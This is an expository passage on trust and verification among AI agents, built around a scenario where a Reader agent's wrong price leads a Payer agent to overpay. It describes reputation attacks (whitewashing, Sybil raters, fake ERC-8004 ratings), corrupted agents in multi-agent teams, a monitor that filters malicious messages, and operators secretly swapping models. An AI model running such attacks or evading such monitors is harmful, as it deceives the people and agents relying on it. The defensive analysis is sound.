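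EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, combines all agents' opinions of one another. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (Aldini, 2016) describes the calculation. Each agent adds 1 for every satisfactory exchange with another agent and subtracts 1 for every unsatisfactory one, then scales these totals so that its trust in all the others sums to 1. An agent's global score is the sum of the trust that others place in it, with each opinion weighted by the global score of the agent that holds it.

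Take three Readers that pass work to one another. A has a net total of 8 good results from B and 2 from C, so it places 0.8 of its trust in B and 0.2 in C. B has 5 from each of the others, and C has 10 from A and none from B. Their scores a, b and c must then satisfy

a = 0.5b + c
b = 0.8a
c = 0.2a + 0.5b

Since the scores sum to 1, a is 5/12, b is 4/12 and c is 3/12, or about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. A network can reach the same scores by repeated weighting, without solving equations. If it starts from A's opinions (0, 0.8, 0.2), one round gives (0.6, 0, 0.4), a second gives (0.4, 0.48, 0.12), and later rounds converge to the three scores above. Starting from B's or C's opinions gives the same result.

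A comes first largely because C places all its trust in A. If C had only one good result from A instead of ten, the scores would not change, since the division discards the amount of evidence. The scores are shares of a fixed total, so A's 0.42 is not its chance of being right, and the Payer can't compare it with 98.75%. EigenTrust can help the company choose among three Readers, but all three might be too unreliable to use unchecked.

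Colluding agents can exploit the circular weighting. If B and C rate only each other, A's score falls to zero however good its work is. The original design limits this by reserving part of the total score for agents that the network's founders trust from the start. Reserving 20% for A would keep its score at 0.2, with B and C sharing the rest. The founders would still need a reason from outside the calculation to choose A.

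### A public score and a private threshold

Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe a reputation score as helping other parties decide whether to transact. Even when all parties see the same score, each has to judge for itself whether the score is high enough. In the models that Aldini reviews, agent i delegates to agent j only if its trust in j reaches i's own threshold, which may depend on how willing i is to cooperate with strangers.

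The threshold should also depend on what the delegator could lose. A Reader with a well-supported public score of 97% is good enough for a company ordering €50 of stationery, which would never pay €100 to reread the contract, but not for the buyer of the pump seals. Labelling agents "trusted" in a registry, or widening an agent's permissions when its score rises, therefore sets a threshold for people whose possible losses the operator can't know.

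A public score may also measure the wrong thing. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. The researchers also had a language model grade comments by 5,000 of the most active agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The grades had almost no correlation with the upvotes the agents received (r = 0.03). The grades came from a single model, though a second model's grades were largely similar. Even so, Moltbook's popularity scores give a buyer little evidence that an agent works carefully.

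Jøsang and colleagues add that reputation gives people an incentive to behave well. For a Reader, the incentive probably acts on its operator, who wants future customers and can pay for a better model.

### How a good record can mislead

The simplest difficulty is scoring new agents. The beta formula gives an untried Reader 0.5, the same score as one that has been right 50 times in 100. Cairn distinguishes the two by reporting a confidence of n/(n + 3), where n is the number of recent ratings, so an unrated agent has a confidence of zero. This shows the lack of evidence more accurately, but it gives nobody a reason to choose the new agent, which can't build a record without work.

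Chard and colleagues simulated a related problem, comparing three ways of assigning work when some agents always gave wrong answers. They scored detection of those agents with F1, which equals 1 when a system finds all of them and flags no others. Random assignment scored 1.00, and assignment in proportion to reputation scored 0.94. A strict filter that sent work only to agents above a minimum score and confidence scored 0.07, because excluded agents received no more jobs and so no more ratings. A trusted agent's record also stops growing when nobody checks its work. Once the Payer stops rereading the Reader's work, it won't notice if that work gets worse. The company has to keep collecting some evidence by occasionally checking trusted agents and giving new agents jobs that it checks in full.

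An agent with a bad record may prefer to leave and return under a new identity, an attack that Aldini lists as whitewashing. Suppose a Reader has made one mistake in ten outputs. It needs 148 more flawless outputs to reach an expected reliability of 98.75%, but under a new name it would need only 78. Starting afresh is quicker whenever the share of mistakes exceeds one in 80, the error rate the company is willing to tolerate, so the agents that gain from a new name are the ones the threshold should exclude. Jøsang and Ismail avoid the problem by assuming that nobody can change identity. A registry can charge for new identities or start newcomers at an expected reliability below 0.5, but either measure also penalises honest newcomers.

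A record can also come mostly from easy work. If 230 of the Reader's 238 clean outputs came from contracts with a single price and eight from contracts with tiered prices, its expected reliability would be 99.6% over the whole record but 9/10, or 90%, for tiered prices alone. The company can keep a separate record for each type of contract, but it would then wait much longer for any of them to become informative.

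Someone can build such a record on purpose. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before completing the purchase. Weighting ratings by transaction value would have made the small sales count for less. In Chard and colleagues' simulation, agents that began well and then gave wrong answers were caught in 95% of cases within the simulated period. But detection could start only after the wrong answers did, which is too late to stop a fraud that needs only one large payment.

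An AI agent can change more suddenly than an eBay seller usually does, because its operator can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name. Suppose the Reader has a record of 238 correct outputs when its vendor switches to a cheaper model that is right 80% of the time. After another 20 outputs, four of them wrong, the formula still gives 98.1%.

The usual remedy is to give older evidence less weight. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of every earlier rating by a factor between 0 and 1 whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the Reader's score would drop to about 77% after those 20 outputs, assuming that the mistakes are evenly spread. But even an endless run of perfect outputs would count as only ten, which caps the score at 11/12, or 91.7%. With a factor high enough for any agent to reach 98.75%, the new model would still score about 94% after the same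 20 outputs.

Cairn halves the weight of evidence every three days. To keep the equivalent of 78 clean outputs on record, an agent would need about 18 new good ratings a day, which few specialised agents will get. Resetting the record whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change would be more precise, but every updated agent would start again with no record, and the operator would have to disclose the change.

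### Fake raters and the ERC-8004 registries

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that pose as independent people or agents, and it can use them as raters. In Chard and colleagues' simulation, agents that gave all their peers the lowest rating did almost no harm as long as they were a minority, but as they approached half of the raters, the system rated nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy. A defence that relies on an honest majority is therefore weak where adding raters is very easy.

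ERC-8004 is a protocol for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single organisation controls. Agents from different companies can use it to look each other up before doing business. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum from 29 January to 13 May 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base from 3 February to 13 May.

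| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

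Most of the registered agents are placeholders. In their summary, Xiong and colleagues describe the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a live service, but they counted services declared in registration files. The share that would answer a request may be even lower.

They argue that a score is usable only under four conditions. One is that the ratings must be commensurable, meaning they measure the same thing on the same scale. In these registries, a number can stand for a mark out of five, a mark out of a hundred, a yes or no, or revenue in dollars. Even ratings labelled "review" mix marks out of five with marks out of a hundred.

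The score must also withstand a few hostile ratings. The registries' built-in summary takes a plain average, and the protocol puts practically no limit on a rating's size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The beta formula would remove this weakness, since one bad outcome after 1,552 good ones would leave the agent at 99.9%. Limiting ratings to 0–100 wouldn't be enough, because the median agent needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

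Groundedness, the third condition, requires each rating to reflect a real interaction. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain had neither proof of a payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that the agents' usual payment system relies on.

Finally, manipulating a reputation should cost more than it can earn, a condition that Xiong and colleagues call economic soundness. One rating is usually enough to fake a reputation, so an attack typically costs between a quarter of a cent and about six cents. Agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of an attack there. The attack is cheap, but little business was at stake. The study doesn't establish that any buyer lost money through a fake rating.

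The protocol's specification warns that the plain average is open to Sybil attacks, and it requires users to choose which reviewers to count. This works for a company that already knows some reliable reviewers, but doesn't help one that turned to the registry because it knew nobody.

### How far the flags can be relied on

To identify coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent each reviewer's account the currency it needed for transaction fees. They followed these payments back and flagged reviewers whose payments came from the same source. They give no error rate for the method. Many people get their first coins from an exchange, so two strangers who used the same exchange could share a source without coordinating. The paper doesn't mention exchanges.

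The payment data raise the same doubt. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of the 770 ratings that declared a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared payment does not indicate whether a rating is genuine. But 669 of the 770 ratings point to payments that did take place on the blockchain. Colluding accounts may have paid each other. A platform may instead have funded its customers' accounts, in which case the method flagged real customers.

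Some evidence of coordination doesn't depend on the flags being accurate. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never acted again. The flagging rule would have missed them because it excludes accounts funded by smart contracts. The method therefore probably errs in both directions, and its percentages are best treated as rough estimates. Coordinated ratings also aren't necessarily favorable. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

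The finding that manipulation is cheap is better supported, since it follows from the protocol's rules and the fees people paid. An owner can't rate its agent from the account that owns it, but it can open another account and use that.

Xiong and colleagues propose six repairs, none of which they built or tested. The registry would use a standard test to check whether agents are live and hide those that fail. It would set a unit and range for each type of rating. It would also replace the plain average with a median or similar measure and cap each reviewer's influence. These changes seem overdue, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Each rating would have to refer to a real payment or task, and influence would cost more as the stakes rise, for instance through a deposit that reviewers lose if their rating is successfully disputed. Finally, the registry would group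 reviewers by their source of funds and limit each group's weight.

The first three repairs are easy to make and worth having, but a median offers no protection once most raters are fake. Requiring payments would raise the cost of fraud only by the fees, because a seller can pay itself through a second account. Grouping accounts by source of funds would catch careless attackers, but others could fund their accounts through an exchange. Requiring a deposit seems the most promising of the six, but someone would have to settle disputes about whether the work was good. None of the repairs deals with an agent that earned its record on easy tasks, or one whose model has been replaced under the same name.

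Fake raters can't distort a record that the company compiles from its own checks. But at €100 per contract, 78 checks cost €7,800 and 238 cost €23,800, while one wrong price loses the company €8,000. The expense makes sense only if the company expects to use the same Reader on similar contracts for a long time.

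## Trust observed in what agents leave unchecked

A record of 238 clean outputs gives the company a good estimate of the Reader's reliability, but it doesn't show whether the Payer behaves any differently because of it. To find out, an experimenter can let the Payer reread contracts for a fee and count how often it does. Measured this way, trust is the checking that an agent forgoes because of its partner's history:

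trust = checks made without the partner's history − checks made with it

Suppose the Payer rereads nine contracts in ten when it knows nothing about the Reader, and two in ten once it has the Reader's record. The measure of trust is the reduction, seven contracts in ten. A Payer that never rereads scores zero, because it accepts outputs by default, with or without the record. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues note in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* that little is known about measuring trust implicitly, without asking the models about it.

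### A game in which checks cost money

Chen (2026) built a game around this idea in *Trust Between AI Agents*. Four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent starts with only its own puzzle and four coins. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself.

In each round an agent can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password assembled from the answers on record. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape and score the coins they have left. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Checking an answer this way uses up an agent's turn as well as a coin, so the agent can't volunteer in that round, and someone dies if the others don't volunteer either.

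A, B and C run on the model under test, while D follows a script that determines when it is right. D always holds the fourth puzzle, so checking that puzzle means checking D. The agents have to infer that D is wrong from a conflicting answer to the fourth puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

Some models are more cautious than others from the start, so Chen compared each model with a copy of itself that reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. The other agents keep a running summary of past games. D was always right in one condition and failed one to three times on a fixed schedule in the others.

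The table shows how many checks A, B and C together made per game on average, with the number aimed at D in brackets. It covers only games in which D was right. Chen reports the totals and D's share of them. The bracketed figures are the product of the two, so they are approximate.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 (1.18) | 1.33 (0.16) | 2.11 (0.52) |
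| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 (1.25) | 2.20 (0.53) | 2.19 (0.54) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 (0.20) | 0.42 (0.06) | 1.18 (0.56) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 (0.08) | 0.63 (0.00) | 2.76 (0.76) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 (0.28) | 1.15 (0.07) | 2.32 (0.46) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 (1.58) | 5.69 (1.38) | 5.17 (1.12) |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by about 41%, but Chen's paper describes this change as statistically significant in the main text and as not significant in the appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking barely changed.

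Most of the checks that the models stopped making were on agents other than D. Opus made about 3.5 fewer checks per game, only one of them on D. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly checked D even without memory, so nearly all of its reduction was in checks on copies of itself. The table is therefore better evidence that agents came to trust a team that works than that they came to trust D.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest in every condition. In the conditions where D sometimes failed, its survival rate was 44%, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1, which scored highest throughout, had a survival rate of 84%, though 68% of its deaths also came from inaction. Chen concludes that compulsory checking is not a safety policy, but the game makes that conclusion hard to avoid because someone dies whenever nobody volunteers, whereas most purchases of pump seals can wait a day.

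### Suspicion after a failure

When D failed in the first game and was right in the next ten, the share of checks aimed at D rose from 7% without memory to 48% for GPT-5.1, and from 3% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Claude models stayed at around 25%, the share an even spread over the four puzzles would give. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro single out the teammate that failed, while the Claude models recheck the whole team.

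When D had failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 1.4 more checks per game on its other teammates than when D was always right. Opus made 0.4 more and Sonnet made no more. Gemini therefore had the largest increase, although Chen classes it as targeting the culprit. Sonnet's total number of checks was practically the same whether or not D had failed, although Chen writes that checking after an early failure settled well above the level for a reliable partner.

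Failures could also reduce trust that had already formed. When D was right for three games and then failed twice, Opus made 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D was reliable. Sonnet made 2.87, compared with 2.20.

The timing of D's failures also affected whom the agents checked. In one schedule D failed in games 1 and 2, and in another it failed in games 1 and 5. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after the consecutive failures but only 24% after the separated ones. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed between the two schedules for either model.

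Chen attributes this to the agents remembering the past as a compressed story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" but two isolated failures don't form a pattern. This is plausible for agents that rely on a running summary, and an experimenter could test it by editing the summaries. But D's failures were also hidden, and the agents may find it easier to trace the problem to D when it occurs in two games in a row.

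### Other explanations for fewer checks

The agents may have learned only that checks waste coins. The comparison with a memoryless copy cannot rule this out, because the copy lacks both D's history and any experience of the game. The comparison between a reliable D and a D that failed once is more informative, since agents in both conditions had played the game before. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus all checked more when D had failed, which a habit of saving coins would not explain. For Sonnet, such a habit explains the totals as well as trust does, but it doesn't explain why Sonnet directed its checks at D after two failures in a row.

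General caution is easier to rule out. A generally cautious model should be cautious with or without memory, so comparing the same model in both conditions removes the effect of general caution.

Chen also considers whether the agents were just doing Bayesian updating, which would still count as trust on Gambetta's account. Chen replies that an agent that counts successes and failures should respond the same way however two failures are arranged. This is nearly right, but three of the nine games in the average for separated failures followed only one failure, so a counting agent would be slightly less suspicious on average. The beta formula gives D an average expected reliability of 0.61 for separated failures and 0.58 for consecutive ones. That gap seems too small to explain the difference between Sonnet's 24% and 57%.

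Opus was still directing 55% of its checks at D in the last three games. A more sophisticated Bayesian might believe that faults cluster and treat two failures in a row as the start of a cluster, but it should check D less once D has been right for several games.

These comparisons rest on small samples, with ten runs for each schedule of failures and five for the reliable partner. The puzzles involve one- and two-digit arithmetic, and D never reacts to what the others do. Developers have since released newer models. The experiment shows that a partner's history can change how much some models check, but its percentages are a poor guide to how much a current model would check a Reader's work on contracts.

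### Whether the checks are worth buying

An agent can respond to its partner's history and still check too much or too little. To judge calibration, one needs to know how much checking would have been right. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which this can be calculated. In each one, a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in turn, such as whether to delegate a task, check the partner's work, help the partner or take over. The instructions state how the partner performs and what everything costs. The expected total cost of an action a after a history h is then

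Q(h, a) = expected cost now + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

where the sum runs over every possible item of feedback o, and V is the lowest expected cost from that point on. The best action is the one with the lowest Q. A check that costs more now can therefore be the right choice if its result improves later decisions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios (96.9%). The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios, and many of their mistakes were unnecessary checks. In 32 scenarios the best first move was not to check, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these 32 scenarios, a check cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

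Of the 108 unnecessary checks, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved a later decision. The Payer would be in this position if Harrow had withdrawn its offer and the company needed the seals at either price. The Payer would know more after rereading Northgate's contract, but it would still buy the same seals.

Models also missed cheaper ways to learn about a partner. In a route-planning scenario, booking the routes of two advisers has an expected first-stage cost of 1.837, while relying on one adviser costs 1.860. But relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower first-stage cost in 14 of 15 scenarios of this kind. Seven of them had a counterpart that offered the information as an audit, and Sonnet 5 bought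 the audit every time.

Sonnet 5 would seem careful to anyone who only counted its checks. Chu and Huang conclude that how often an agent checks is an inadequate measure of its calibration. Chen's measure has the same problem if one reads a large reduction in checking as good judgement, since the agent may have stopped making the useful checks.

The models in these scenarios were told the Reader's exact odds, which a Payer at work never is. GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that it can act sensibly on those odds, but not that it could work them out from a messy log. Knowing the exact odds doesn't always lead to good decisions either. When the researchers supplied the correct probabilities in 24 scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight earlier mistakes but made five new ones.

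### Teaching a model to use its peers' history

Models may also ignore a peer's history when its current answer looks convincing. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained small models to answer questions with the help of two peers, one that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. They then swapped the peers' roles without warning. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse, but when Qwen 2.5-3B could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, because it had mostly been judging the peers' current answers.

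Their remedy separates the two judgements. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then receives the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history. A persuasive answer therefore can't influence its view of who is reliable. For small models, the researchers added reinforcement learning, with one reward for naming the most reliable peer and another for answering the question correctly.

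In the harder of two tests, each model had four peers and a history of five questions. One peer was always right, while the other three argued persuasively for wrong answers. On 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% without the history and 97.8% with the two-step method. A trained Qwen 3-4B improved from 70.0% to 82.2%. In the other test, where the peers were four different models trying to answer correctly, results were mixed. On 40 science questions from the GPQA benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 92.5% to 85.0%, a difference of three questions. Zhou and colleagues suspect the model had nothing to learn from the strongest peer, which was also Gemini 3 Flash.

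The histories in these tests don't include the correct answers, so the model has to judge from its own knowledge whether its peers were right. In the harder test on GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer in 92.5% of cases when it saw only the peers' answers. Qwen 3-8B did so in 40% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Weak models are the least able to recognise the reliable peers they most need. This is similar to how a weak checker inflates the record of a bad Reader.

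The peers were also unusually easy to tell apart, with five right answers against none. If one peer were right 95% of the time and another 90%, both would answer all five questions correctly about 46% of the time.

The method also makes a model more vulnerable when a trusted peer goes wrong. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash's score on GPQA fell from 97.5% to 35.0%, far below the 90% it achieves alone. Zhou and colleagues take the drop as proof that the model now uses the history, which it is, though they also warn of over-reliance on peers that later fail. If q is the share of questions on which the trusted peer goes wrong in this way, the model does better with its peers than alone only when

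97.5 − 62.5q > 90

so q must be below 12%. With 40 questions this is a rough figure, and other models were less dependent on the trusted peer. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.0% to 75.0%.

*Epistemic Context Learning* summarises each peer's overall reliability, so it could miss that a Reader is good with simple contracts but bad with tiered prices. *Σ-Mem* (2026) proposes keeping a separate, continuously updated record for each peer on each type of task. It also accounts for relationships between peers, since several may agree only because they share a bias.

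*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) reports that remembering which peers were worth consulting changed whom agents consulted, but it detected no gain in accuracy. Researchers gave each of six agents one passage bearing on a question. Two passages contained evidence and four were distractions. The agents built up statistics on which peers were worth consulting, and before a second set of questions the researchers erased these statistics, restored them or shuffled them between peers. A better memory of peers doesn't necessarily produce better answers, because an agent that chooses the right peer still has to receive the useful fact and revise its answer correctly.

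### Judging messages by a model's attention

A peer's history says little about a message that is out of character. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, therefore built a monitor that examines each message between agents. It runs on Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, and uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. The model computes these weights in parallel sets called heads. For each head, the monitor takes the weights α₁ to αₙ that the last token places on the n tokens of the message and calculates their geometric mean:

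(α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging this over the model's layers gives one number per head, or 32 numbers for each message. The researchers trained six simple statistical classifiers on these numbers, using more than 20,000 messages that each had a single fault or none. The classifiers estimate whether a message is factually wrong, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The monitor blocks a message if it scores above a threshold for any of these faults. It also removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries.

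He and colleagues tested the monitor on teams in which an attacker had corrupted an agent or its messages. It caught between 77% and 90% of the malicious messages, compared with 50% to 68% when a language model rated the messages directly. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages on questions that the team solved correctly without an attack. One attack was meant to make the team refuse its task. On physics questions, in a team where every agent could message every other, the filter reduced this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%, and adding the removal rule reduced it to 1.4%. The rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones.

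The monitor reduces accuracy even when nobody is attacking. He and colleagues put the loss at under 2%, but their results show the error rate rising by as much as 4.1 percentage points, from 28.7% to 32.8%, on one set of programming tasks.

The removal rule works best against agents that misbehave nearly all the time. A Reader that gets one contract in 20 wrong would stay far below the 80% threshold, and so would an agent that behaves well for months before committing a single fraud. He et al. argue that the message filter would catch such a fraud, but they did not test this.

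The filter is worst at detecting factual errors. The threshold that catches 91% of them also flags 33% of messages that contain none, so the system refers doubtful cases to another model with access to Google Search. The Reader's message, "Northgate, €4.80 per seal", is clear, relevant and consistent. A web search would not find Northgate's draft contract, so the monitor would have to open the contract and find the minimum order to catch the mistake.

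## What a check establishes

Verification is a procedure that tests a stated claim about an output and can show it to be false. Opening Northgate's contract to look at the minimum order would be verification. A procedure that never rejects anything is not, however thorough it looks. Verification supports only the claim it tested.

Most checks on an agent's output test one of four claims:

- Content: the output is correct.
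- Origin: it came from the stated source, and nobody has altered it since.
- Execution: the stated model produced it from the stated inputs.
- Authority: the agent had permission to produce it, or to act on it.

The last three can all be true while the first is false. Suppose the Reader had signed its record, its vendor had proved that the advertised model read Northgate's contract, and company rules allowed the Reader to extract prices and the Payer to send approved suppliers up to €60,000. Northgate's price for 10,000 seals would still be €6.40. Conversely, an impostor running an unknown model without permission could send the Payer the right price.

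Much of the recent work on agent security deals with origin, execution and authority. An Internet-Draft by Sharif (a proposal, not a standard) lists three questions about an agent's action that Internet protocols do not yet provide a way to answer: which agent performed it, whether the agent was authorised, and whether others can verify the evidence independently. All three questions could have had satisfactory answers for the €48,000 payment.

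*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation as a verifiable claim, such as one about an agent's model version or permissions, that another party "can use without trusting the issuer on its word". Few attestations meet that standard, because a signature lets the recipient verify who made a statement, but the recipient usually still has to trust the issuer that it is true. In practice, the term is more often used loosely for a signed statement, by a party or by hardware, that it ran or observed something.

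### Checking the content

The most direct check on a price is to compare it with the document it came from. The company needs to know whether Northgate's contract gives €4.80 as the price for 10,000 seals, not just whether "4.80" appears somewhere in it. The checker has to find the price schedule, pick the row whose range includes 10,000, and compare its price with the record. The price in that row is €6.40, so the record fails.

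This check takes much less work if the Reader has to name the row it used, because confirming a passage is easier than finding it. The checker reads one line, sees that it applies to orders above 50,000, and rejects the record. But this only saves work on claims that a single passage can settle. Anyone who acts on the price also assumes that no other clause, such as a surcharge for small orders or an amendment in an annex, changes it. The checker has to read the whole contract to support that assumption, although finding one such clause is enough to refute it. The check is also only as current as the checker's copy. If Northgate has since sent a new draft, the price can match that copy exactly and still be out of date.

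Recalculation repeats a computation from its inputs, so it can catch only errors made after its starting point. The Payer started its multiplication from the recorded unit price. If it had started from the quantity and the schedule, it would have got €64,000, which is above the budget.

Software tests apply the same idea to a program. Suppose the company has an agent write a program that calculates the total price of an order of seals. The correct program charges €6.40 a seal for orders of up to 50,000 and €4.80 for every seal in a larger order. A tester runs it on 10,000 seals, which should give €64,000, and on 60,000 seals, which should give €288,000. A program that switches to the lower price at exactly 50,000 passes both tests but understates the price of a 50,000-seal order by €80,000. A third test at 50,000 would catch the fault, but only if the tester thought to include it.

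Tests can also reject good work. A careful programmer might write a test requiring that a larger order never cost less than a smaller one. Under Northgate's schedule, 50,000 seals cost €320,000 and 50,001 cost €240,004.80, so the correct program fails the test.

A formal proof covers every quantity at once. Someone writes a specification in a logical language, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms each step of an argument that the program meets it. Finding the argument may take enormous effort, but checking it is mechanical and usually fast. However, the specification itself can be wrong. Many discounts apply only to the units beyond a threshold, and if whoever wrote the specification wrongly assumed that Northgate's did, an order of 60,000 would come to €368,000 instead of €288,000. The program would then overpay by €80,000 even if the proof were flawless. This is why the agents' proof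 of Fermat's Last Theorem needed a separate comparison to confirm that Lean had checked the intended theorem.

No comparable proof is available for the agent that writes the program. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, notes that a simple rule-based bot can be formally verified against its specification but a language model with 13 billion parameters cannot, at least with current proof systems. The survey describes this as a general tension, in which each generation of agents can do more but is harder to verify.

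The Analyst's recommendation has no specification to meet. A checker can test parts of it, such as whether its figures match the Researcher's or whether the Analyst considered delivery dates as instructed. Beyond that, a human or agent reviewer can only offer a second judgement.

### Checking the origin

To sign a record, the Reader's software computes a hash, a short number that changes if any character of the record changes, and uses a secret key to derive a signature from the hash. The Payer tests the signature against the record with the matching public key. The test takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer. The model's size doesn't affect the time, because the Payer examines only the text and the signature.

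A signature is valid only for the exact text that was signed. If software between the two agents rewrites a price of 4.80 as 4.8, the signature no longer matches, even though the price is the same. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), which proposes a protocol for dealings between agents, avoids this problem by pairing signatures with a published rule (RFC 8785) that gives every record a single written form.

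A provenance record extends this to an output's whole history. For the pump seals, one entry could contain a hash of the contract file and the row the Reader used, and later entries could record what the Researcher and the Analyst added. If each entry includes the previous entry's hash, nobody can change an old entry without breaking the links after it. *Mandato* (2026) proposes this kind of chained log for agents' actions, anchored in the trust services that European law already recognises. *Trust Without Trusting* describes a scheme in which both parties to an interaction sign its record, which is then fixed on a blockchain so that neither can rewrite it later.

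An intact chain can contain false statements. If the Reader enters "reviewed both contracts in full", the chain shows only that the Reader made this claim and that nobody has edited it. The entry naming the row would be more useful, because an Analyst that followed it would find the words "over 50,000". Provenance can replace a €100 rereading with a check of one line, though it doesn't establish that a price is right.

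The prototype in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) uses elaborate cryptography to protect the signing of an agent's work, but it writes its audit records to an ordinary log without chaining or signatures. The paper recommends adding both before real use.

Records also help after a loss. Cloud Security Alliance's *From Security to Proof of AI Trust* recommends that an agent state what it is about to do, and why, and sign the statement before acting. According to the page, the signature won't guarantee wisdom, but "it will guarantee attribution." If someone has stolen the key, however, the signature identifies the wrong party. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses "attribution" in a more demanding sense, to mean assigning causal responsibility for an outcome. The signature on the €48,000 payment identifies the Payer, and an investigator would need the linked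 records to trace it back to the Reader.

### Checking which model ran

A valid signature shows that the sender held the Reader's key, but not that the Reader still runs on the same model. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, warn that agents with valid identities and good reputations can secretly swap models. They point out that SPIFFE, an industry standard for identifying running software, attests which machine or container is running but not which model weights. Adding the model's hash to the agent's identity document doesn't solve the problem, since an operator can publish one model's hash and run another.

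Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour with the behaviour expected of its declared model. This could expose a crude swap of one model for another, but it only tests whether the agent behaves like the declared model. A cheaper model that does equally well on the measured qualities would pass, even if it handled tiered prices less well.

This matters in practice to the company because the Reader's track record is evidence only about the model that produced it. A check on execution can therefore support the price indirectly, by showing that the record still applies.

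The obvious test is to run the model again and compare the results. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so two runs can differ even if both were done honestly. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) addresses this by fixing the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. With the same model, prompt, settings, seed, software and hardware, a second run should reproduce the first token by token.

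A validator doesn't have to start from the beginning. To check an output from its jth token onwards, it gives the model

x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁

where the x's are the tokens of the original prompt and the y's are the output so far. It then generates the next few tokens and compares them with the output. A mismatch means that the stated computation did not produce that stretch.

Chong and colleagues tried this with Llama 3, apparently the 8-billion-parameter version, on a single graphics processor. Generating a 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds. Regenerating the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about a twelfth as long, and regenerating the last 400 took 19.85 seconds.

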